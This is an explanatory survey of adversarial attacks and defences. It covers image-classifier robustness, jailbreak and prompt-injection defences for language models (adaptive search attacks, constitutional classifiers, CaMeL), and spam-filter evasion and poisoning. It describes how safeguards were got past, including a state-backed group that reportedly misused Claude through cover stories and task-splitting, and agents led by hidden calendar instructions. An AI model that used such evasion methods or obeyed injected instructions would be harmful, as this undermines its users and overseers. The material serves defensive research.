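*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that sit outside a language model and check its prompts or answers. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Under these assumptions, it proves that for some models an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

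These results apply to filters with limited computing power and no access to the model's internal workings. A defender may be able to avoid them by building the safeguards into the model or by giving the filter comparable resources. The theorem on prompts shows only that vulnerable models exist, not that today's models are among them or how often an attacker would succeed against an ordinary filter.

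Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove a more general result about learning tasks. For every such task, at least one of the following exists:

- a watermark, which is a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets the owner of a model recognise copies of it;
- an adversarial defence, which protects a model against efficient attackers;
- a transferable attack, which efficiently produces inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every efficient defender.

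The theorem requires the attacker's inputs to be indistinguishable from real ones, but it sets no perturbation budget. Its claim about "every task" also has conditions, which *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) sets out, including that programs much smaller than the attacker is allowed must be able to learn the task with an error below 1/7. The same paper notes that a watermark implies a transferable attack, so the essential choice is between a defence and an attack that works on everyone.

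Głuch and colleagues use cryptography to show that tasks with transferable attacks exist. They also prove that every task with bounded VC dimension has a defence against all attackers. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, so a bound on it limits how complicated the task can be. The theorem does not determine which side wins for a given task outside this group, such as recognising harmful requests to a language model.

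## How have defences against adversarial examples and jailbreaks held up?

Most published defences have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 re-examined 32 defences for image classifiers and found that almost none except adversarial training protected as well as their inventors had claimed. Defences for language models did no better in a large test in 2025. However, some deployed safeguards now take experts hours to break instead of minutes, and some newer designs limit what an attacker gains by deceiving a model.

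### Ten detectors

The first defences tried to make networks label altered images correctly. Most did little good, so researchers turned to detecting altered images and rejecting them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows every detail of it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters.

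One detector, a network with an additional class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at this network instead of the original one, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, it could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

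Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were also much weaker than their inventors believed against an attacker who knew nothing about them. The inventors could have discovered this by testing their detectors against a stronger attack that already existed.

### Nine defences from one conference

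In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were said to withstand a white-box attacker but came without proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning they disrupted the signal an attacker follows to find a harmful change but did not remove the harmful changes.

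Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But because the rounded image still looks much like the original, the attacker can run the full defence to get the network's output and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

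With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the attacks did not contradict the original claims about it. The other kept 15% at half that budget.

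### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Defenders learned from these failures and began testing their work against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. Most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than undefended ones. They sent their results to the defences' inventors, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

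The inventors' own adaptive tests had missed these weaknesses. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used attacks that optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have found an error. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks built only from known techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. The randomised ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag broke in 2022 failed for a similar reason.

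Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists. We should therefore give little weight to a new defence's reported accuracy until people who want to break it have tried.

### What adversarial training has achieved

Adversarial training probably survived because it prepares the defender for an attacker who moves second, so the attacker gains less by adapting to it. Most of the defences that failed had been prepared for attacks that weren't adapted to them.

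RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the progress of this approach. It tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. These are the best CIFAR-10 results by year of publication, as of April 2026, when attacks can change each colour value by at most 8/255.

| Best model published in | Accuracy without attack | Best known accuracy under attack |
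|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | 94.8% | 0.0% |

The best model gets 26.3% of images wrong under attack, including 6.3% that it also gets wrong without an attack, so the attacker adds about 20 percentage points of error. That is a large improvement on 2018, but far from the minimum error measured for this dataset and attack budget, which is zero. The model's training data included 300 million synthetic images, compared with 60,000 real images in CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation that robust classifiers need much more data than ordinary ones. No model published after 2024 had beaten it on the leaderboard, which only includes models that people submit.

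Even AutoAttack can be too weak for a particular defence. The model with the highest AutoAttack score fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, and into second place, when someone adapted the attack to it. A 2020 model fell from 18.5% to 7.4% in the same way. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites adaptive tests so that defenders don't design models only to do well against AutoAttack.

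Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar structure. The second figure is a better estimate of how much accuracy adversarial training itself removes. For the ten most robust models, the gap from the best ordinary model was 5.9 points.

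Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to other kinds of change. Proofs of robustness avoid the problem of weak tests, but they cover fewer images. The only model the leaderboard lists with a proof is 44.7% accurate without an attack and has a guaranteed accuracy of 32.2% under attack.

Commercial systems remain vulnerable to old methods. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to compute small changes to images, then submitted the altered images to products whose internals they couldn't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a product misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the model. They used PGD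 and a 2016 approach to transferring attacks between models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a calendar entry. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages or deleting files.

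In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against these attacks. Three reword the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. The first follows gradients, as image attacks do. In the second, a language model learns by reinforcement which attempts score well. In the third, which they call search, a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts so far. The fourth relied on people, more than 500 of whom competed for $20,000 in prizes. They tested each defence with the attacks that seemed most suitable for it, so no defence faced all four families and only one faced gradient attacks.

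Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. The table gives some of their results for prompt injection, tested on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The fixed attack is a standard template that is not adapted to the defence. The search made up to 800 attempts per pair.

| Defence | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
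|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

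The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence stopped about as many attacks as Gemini with PIGuard, the strongest of the six defences. PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded three times in four, so a developer who had run only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

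Nasr and colleagues say that defences based on rewording the prompt gave no improvement over an undefended model. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't fit this claim well, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 cases, although they note that the search's results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a bigger budget would make the search more successful against GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

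A simple program finds harmful changes to images far more reliably than a person can, but people do better at attacking language models. Programs have more trouble searching text because they can't change a word by a tiny amount, and changing a whole word can have unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient method makes about 256,000 queries to produce a string of 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In 29 scenarios that both an automated search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors collectively in 100%.

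The comparison favours the human attackers, because a scenario counted as a success if any of them beat it and up to several hundred tried, while the search had a single run of 800 queries. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled individual was therefore about as effective as the search, and the human attackers got a perfect score because many people tried.

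### Agents and repeated attempts

Other tests of agents also show that fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with a success rate above 50% against each.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, measures how often an attacker succeeds when it can keep trying after a failure. A language model attacked three leading models in 21 scenarios, reading each reply before trying again. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

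The increase may come more from repetition than from learning, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each have a 14% chance of producing at least one success. The published averages don't separate the two effects. The models under attack also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not detect and respond to repeated attempts, as a deployed system might.

Models with similar average attack success rates can have different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent, but in one scenario the attacker succeeded against Claude 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. If attackers can choose the scenario, the rate in the weakest one matters more than the average. Using three attacking models instead of one also uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks, so a test with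 a single attacker can miss many of them.

### How much the record proves

These results come from attackers with plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. Their search also had access to the confidence score of any filter it was run against, and it could send hundreds of failed attacks without having its account closed. An attacker with his own copy of the agent can practise under much the same conditions, but the high success rates may not apply to someone who can reach the target only through a monitored account.

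A fixed attack resembles an attacker who moves first, but the adaptive attacks also had feedback and many more attempts, so the jump from near zero to above 90% does not measure second-mover advantage alone. These effects can be roughly separated using MELON's results on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that used no information about MELON but could keep trying against the defended system succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used exact details of how MELON worked succeeded 95%. In this case, retries and feedback contributed more than knowledge of the defence.

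Researchers also don't choose the defences they attack at random. Athalye and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem by taking all the defences of one type from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, but they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported every case. Nasr and colleagues excluded one group of defences because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Researchers also gain little from publishing a failed attempt to break a defence, so stronger defences may get less attention.

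Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because they count different things. In the human competition, somebody eventually beat every challenge, a rate of 100%, but fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded. The 100% figure is the relevant one if a single success would be catastrophic and the attacker can share it, while the lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user making one attempt would experience. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own results may not be comparable between defences, because they kept each defence's original test where they could.

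The tests still contradict the inventors' stated or implied claims that attackers would almost never succeed against these defences. The tests are much weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed on a monitored product, or about defences that work on a different principle.

### Safeguards that take longer to break

Some companies have made their deployed models considerably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found one in every system they examined, but that the search takes increasing amounts of expert time for certain models and kinds of request. According to Computer Weekly, the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*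 (2025) puts the increase at about 40-fold.

The defence can still be broken, but breaking it now costs more. If an expert charged $200 an hour, ten hours would cost $2,000, which would deter someone who is merely curious but not a well-funded group. A universal jailbreak also takes little effort to reuse until the developer notices and blocks it. Protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

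Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the best-documented example of such a safeguard, are filters that check both the user's messages and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first trial, which Anthropic described in early 2025, outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

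Anthropic then built a version that interfered less with ordinary use. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the filters and 86% without them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but raised the cost of running the model by nearly a quarter. When Anthropic invited the public to attack this version, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

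The filters also failed, but breaking them took far more work than breaking the defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself, which is a reason for caution, though it offered people money to break the filters and published the failures. The filters also had a narrower scope than most defences, covering only a limited set of dangerous topics. A developer can accept more false alarms on those topics than across all of a model's uses.

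### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit what they gain by it. The defences that Nasr and colleagues left out work this way. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design".

CaMeL uses two language models. One reads the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the outside material but cannot take any actions. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks a rule about where that information may go.

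Suppose a user asks an agent to email tomorrow's agenda to Bob, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the calendar to send the attacker a copy. The plan has one step that reads the calendar and another that sends the result to Bob. Even if the hidden instruction fools the model that reads the calendar, that model can't send an email or add a step to the plan. Repeated attempts don't help the attacker, because the safeguard doesn't depend on the model detecting the hidden instruction.

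An attacker can still corrupt the information itself. If the calendar lists a meeting at noon when it is at ten, Bob will receive the wrong time. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a particular email says, no plan can be complete until a model has read the email. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that designs like this suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss of usefulness is smaller than PIGuard's, and in return the user gets a guarantee against certain actions.

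This kind of design does little against jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the request himself. If he wants forbidden content, the model can supply it in its answer without taking any action.

### What real attackers do

In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" that researchers usually study more sophisticated attacks than companies encounter. They looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which compared the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands' pages. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, and there was no sign that they had calculated the best change to make.

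Later reports about language models describe similar behaviour. In January 2025, Google said that government-backed groups had tried to misuse its Gemini model with basic measures or publicly available jailbreaks, and had failed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got past the model's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security work and by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. It broke into a few of its targets without needing the automated attacks in the research literature.

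Attackers seem more likely to use simple attacks because they work well enough than because defences stop sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues note that stickers or unusual images often achieve the same result as an invisible change to a picture, and that adversarial examples have had few practical consequences for most of their history. An attacker who can succeed with a cover story has no reason to run 800 queries, so the scarcity of advanced attacks is weak evidence of how well defences would resist them.

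Attacks that alter images invisibly may become more common. Zhang and colleagues argue that invisible changes are more useful now that people ask chatbots to check photographs or compare products. A sticker on a picture would make the user suspicious, but an invisible change would not. We can't tell from incident reports how often these attacks already happen, because the reports include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

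## Who has been winning in spam filtering?

Email providers have largely beaten bulk spam, even though a filter that checks only the text of a message is easy to fool. Providers also consider who sent the message and how other recipients react to it. For a time, banks and card networks cut off some spammers' income. Fraudsters who write to a single chosen victim have done much better than bulk spammers.

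### Adding innocent words

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter scored each word, but a real spammer usually has to guess. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) tested how well guessing works. They added words at random to a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software, making 1,000 versions at each length. They then ran these through two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, the second of which sorts messages into spam, legitimate and unsure.

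| Words added | Accepted as legitimate, words from a dictionary | Accepted, common English words | Accepted, common words, after SpamBayes had trained on the original advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 735 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

SpamBayes accepted none of the versions with 50 common words but marked 984 of them as unsure. CRM114 caught every version of every length. Wittel and Wu suspected that it treated some of the random word sequences as typical of spam.

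Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the SpamBayes test and got 319 of 1,000 versions through by adding only 50 common words. His advertisement was less blatant than the one in the original test. Without added words, it scored 0.93 out of 1 for spam, whereas the original scored 1. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) criticises Wittel and Wu for using messages with minimal headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Filters use headers as well as text, so the test made SpamBayes look weaker than it would be on real mail. The article also describes an experiment in which random words got only 0.04% of spam through, and the attack worked only when the spammer could see which messages had arrived.

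In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much this feedback helps a spammer. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, like the filter in Dalvi's experiments, and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

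A spammer who can see whether the filter blocks his messages starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until it is blocked. That message is barely over the filter's threshold. He then adds each word in the dictionary to it separately, and any word that gets it through is a "good word". With more test messages, he can also find the strongest good words.

| Spammer's method | Test messages needed | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
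|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | Never works | Never works |
| Common English words | 0 | 898 or more | 845 or more |
| Words far more common in ordinary text than in spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found | 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Strongest good words | 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. The third row gives ranges because the results depend on where the spammer gets his ordinary text. News articles worked best against one filter and worst against the other, so without feedback he wouldn't know which source to use.

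The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but a spammer could beat it by adding nine words to a message. It gave some words very large weights, which made it more accurate but also easier to exploit. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words.

Sending the test messages is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable if they get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider that uses one filter for all its users is therefore a more attractive target.

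Lowd and Meek's attacks reduced the amount of spam that two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. The only remedy they found was to retrain the filters often. After retraining on mail that included some of the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack, but the spammer in this test kept using the same list of words. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

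### Poisoning the filter

Attackers can also exploit retraining. In Barreno and colleagues' imagined example, the watch seller trained a filter to treat his words as harmless. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead make a filter treat harmless words as suspicious. He sends messages containing an entire English dictionary. The victim's organisation correctly labels them as spam and retrains its filter on them, so ordinary words begin to count against a message. The filter then blocks legitimate mail until people switch it off, which lets all the spam in.

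They tested this on SpamBayes, using real mail from Enron, the American energy company, with spam added by others. With about 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, the filter made so many mistakes that most users would have been better off without it. The attack is less subtle than this percentage suggests, because the messages are extremely long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained about seven times as many words as all the other messages combined.

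A second attack aims at a single message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam full of words he expects the bid to contain, such as the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate emails, with 300 attack messages for each and a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of an email's words, the filter no longer classified 60% of the target emails as legitimate.

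As a defence, they also proposed training the filter with and without each new message and rejecting any message that makes it noticeably worse. In a small trial, this caught all the dictionary messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the second attack because the damage appears only when the rival's bid arrives.

Mason (2008) pointed out in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that a 2004 report had described a very similar attack and that he hadn't seen spammers use it. One likely reason is that a spammer who ruins a filter has to do the work himself but shares the benefit with every other spammer. A contractor trying to block a rival's bid has a better motive, though he would leave far less evidence.

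### How much spam reached the inbox

Also in 2008, computer scientists in California got a rare inside view of a spam campaign. The spam came from Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through a layer of relays, and the researchers ran some of those relays. They changed the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked went to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They also added their own email accounts to the spammers' lists to see where the messages ended up.

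Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send 348 million pharmacy advertisements through these relays. The receiving mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million, or about 24%, and most providers then filtered the mail again. In the researchers' test accounts, Hotmail let none of the advertisements into the inbox, Yahoo let in about one in 58,000, and Gmail about one in 15,000. A commercial filter at their university let in about one in 760. These inbox rates come from one campaign and a few accounts, but they are far below the success rates of the good-word attacks.

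Many of Storm's computers soon appeared on a shared blacklist of internet addresses known to send spam, a problem that rewording the messages could not solve. Most domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's messages once it was on the list. More than three quarters of the computers that stayed off the list never reported delivering anything.

Blacklists, a simple form of sender reputation, work only if spammers can't easily pretend to be somebody else, so providers also ask senders to authenticate their mail. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature. With DMARC, the owner publishes what a receiver should do with messages that fail these checks. Since 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Google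 said in 2023 that an earlier, looser requirement had cut unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%.

Authentication shows which domain a message came from, not whether the sender is honest. A spammer can buy a cheap domain and authenticate his mail. But the new domain has no record of sending wanted mail, and its reputation falls as people report his messages as spam.

Spam reports from users are much more useful to a large provider than to a small one. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a new kind of spam soon after it arrives, and the provider blocks the campaign after 50 reports. A spammer whose messages all get past the filter will reach about 50,000 inboxes before the block. If he planned to send 10 million messages, the provider stops 99.5% of them. A company with 1,000 mailboxes would expect only one report, so it could not learn of the campaign in time from its own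 users.

The spammer can vary his messages so that the provider doesn't recognise them as one campaign, but he then has to vary the links and the sending computers too, since these can also identify him. An attacker who needs only one success could get past a filter that misses one message in 15,000 by trying often enough. But a pharmacy spammer needs millions of deliveries, and each one gives the provider more information about him.

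### What the spam earned

The 348 million advertisements led to 10,522 visits to the copied pharmacy and 28 purchase attempts, or one attempt for every 12 million messages. The attempted orders totaled $2,731.88. The site showed an error message at the checkout, so the researchers had to assume that these people would have paid.

They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have had sales of about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on the days when Storm was sending the advertisements. If Storm had sent them every day for a year, sales would have come to about $3.5 million, and the spammer would probably have had to give half of that to the pharmacy's operators.

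Botnet owners reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so sending the 348 million advertisements would have cost more than $25,000. A spammer who hired a botnet for this campaign would have lost most of his money. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, since they could send messages for far less. The researchers also warned against applying their figures to other campaigns.

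Filters made the pharmacy business less profitable, but they didn't stop Storm from growing. The researchers also followed a campaign of fake electronic postcards meant to trick people into installing software that would add their computers to the botnet. Of 84 million postcards, 316 led someone to run the harmless program that the researchers had substituted. That is one in 265,000, nearly 50 times the rate for pharmacy sales. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could bring Storm between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day.

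### Cutting off the payments

Spammers who sell things need a way to collect payment. In 2011, many of the same researchers published a study of how spam-advertised shops for medicines, software and replica watches took their customers' money. They tried to place 120 orders and traced the 76 for which a bank authorised payment. These payments went to only 13 banks, and three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

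Shops could easily replace most of the other things they relied on. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered web hosting. But opening a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks. The researchers argued that if Western banks refused to pay the banks known to serve these shops, they could update their list of refused banks faster than the shops could find new banks.

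A weaker version of this already existed. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that banks' contracts with Visa and MasterCard forbid merchants from selling goods illegal in the customer's country. A brand owner can make a test purchase, see which bank takes the payment, and complain to the card network. Unless the bank successfully contests the complaint, it has to stop the sales or face growing fines.

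Microsoft began making such complaints in November 2011. That month, a programme that paid spammers to advertise pirated software told them its bank had frozen its accounts. According to Savage (2013), a member of the research group, 90% of these programmes closed, and the remaining advertisers refused to sell Microsoft products. He told Krebs on Security that one software company had acted so quickly against every bank that handled the group's test purchases that it almost shut down the whole trade.

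Savage helped to develop this approach, and part of the effect may be due to a regional banking crisis that, at about the same time, caused trouble for a Latvian bank that processed many of the software payments. But the group also checked what happened to individual merchant accounts after a complaint, and all but a handful went out of use within 30 days.

The pharmacies held out better. One lost its accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia after complaints, opened another at each bank, lost those too, and moved to two banks in China. Payment processors also learned to filter out the defenders who were investigating them. McCoy (2016) describes how processors built systems to reject test purchases while accepting real customers, and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

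### The cost to everyone else

Spammers can earn little and still do a lot of damage. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in losses for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States and the revenue estimate covers the whole world.

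*The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes Rao and Reiley on the costs of spam. People waste time on advertisements and miss real messages that went to the junk folder. Companies pay for filters and for more than five times the server capacity they would need without spam. The total therefore includes the cost of defence, but Rao and Reiley say the total would be much higher if companies had not invested in blocking spam.

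Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts the volume at about 100 billion spam messages a day. At that volume, revenue of $200 million a year would come to about $5.50 per million messages, compared with about $8 per million for the Storm campaign. This suggests that Storm's poor sales were not unusual, although the two figures are not independent, because Rao and Reiley based their revenue estimate on studies like the one of Storm.

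Spam has become a smaller share of email since then. The security company Kaspersky put it at 72% of all messages in 2012 and 47% in 2024. These figures measure what spammers send, not what people receive, so they don't show how well filters work. A spammer facing a better filter might give up or send more messages to make the same number of sales.

Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and said in 2023 that this came to nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages would still get through daily. Google also claimed in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. By comparison, Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of the mail that users had labelled legitimate, though some of those labels were wrong. If Google's figures are roughly right, its filters let through far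 less spam and block far less wanted mail than a filter that relies mainly on text.

### Fraud aimed at one person

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about this fraud in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, up from about $360 million in 2016. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. The average loss per complaint in 2024 was about $129,000, which Storm's pharmacy would have needed 16 billion messages to earn.

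A provider's usual advantages help little against this kind of fraud. The fraudster may send a single message, so nobody has reported it before. It may contain no link or attachment, and a request to pay an invoice looks much like any other. If he has broken into a supplier's real account, the message also passes authentication and comes from a sender with an excellent reputation. The filter can't block such messages without also blocking honest ones.

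The fraudster still has to persuade someone to send the money. A company can protect itself by phoning the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details. This check works even if the filter missed the message, but it takes time, and some employees will skip it.

### Spam written by language models

Fraudsters used to have to research and write each targeted message themselves, but language models can now do much of this work. In 2025, Barracuda, which sells email filters, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that language models had written 51% of spam by April, but only 14% of business email compromise messages. KnowBe4, another security company, reported the same year that 83% of the phishing emails it had examined showed some use of AI. These figures are hard to compare because the samples differ and "some use" could mean no more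 than corrected grammar.

The Barracuda figures don't show whether these messages evade filters more often, because the sample included only messages that Barracuda's own systems had detected. The strongest evidence of evasion is still the kind of test in *Next-Generation Phishing*, where rewording by language models made Gmail's filter less accurate. Bulk spammers also need computers and domains that providers will trust, so new wording solves only part of their problem.

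Language models may matter more for targeted fraud. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When a language model researched the recipients online and wrote each a personal message, 54% clicked on the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while a generic phishing email got 12%. The experiment didn't test whether a filter would stop the messages. But if criminals can write to thousands of people individually at almost no cost, email providers will have fewer similar messages to compare.

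### Messages that nobody counts

A provider can't count the spam it fails to recognise. It can estimate the number from users' reports, but the estimate depends on how much of the spam they report. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000,000 spam messages and users report 1,000 others. If the provider assumes they reported everything that got through, it will calculate that the filter blocked 99.9% of spam. If they actually reported one message in ten, 10,000 got through and the filter blocked 99.0%, so people received ten times as much spam as the provider thought.

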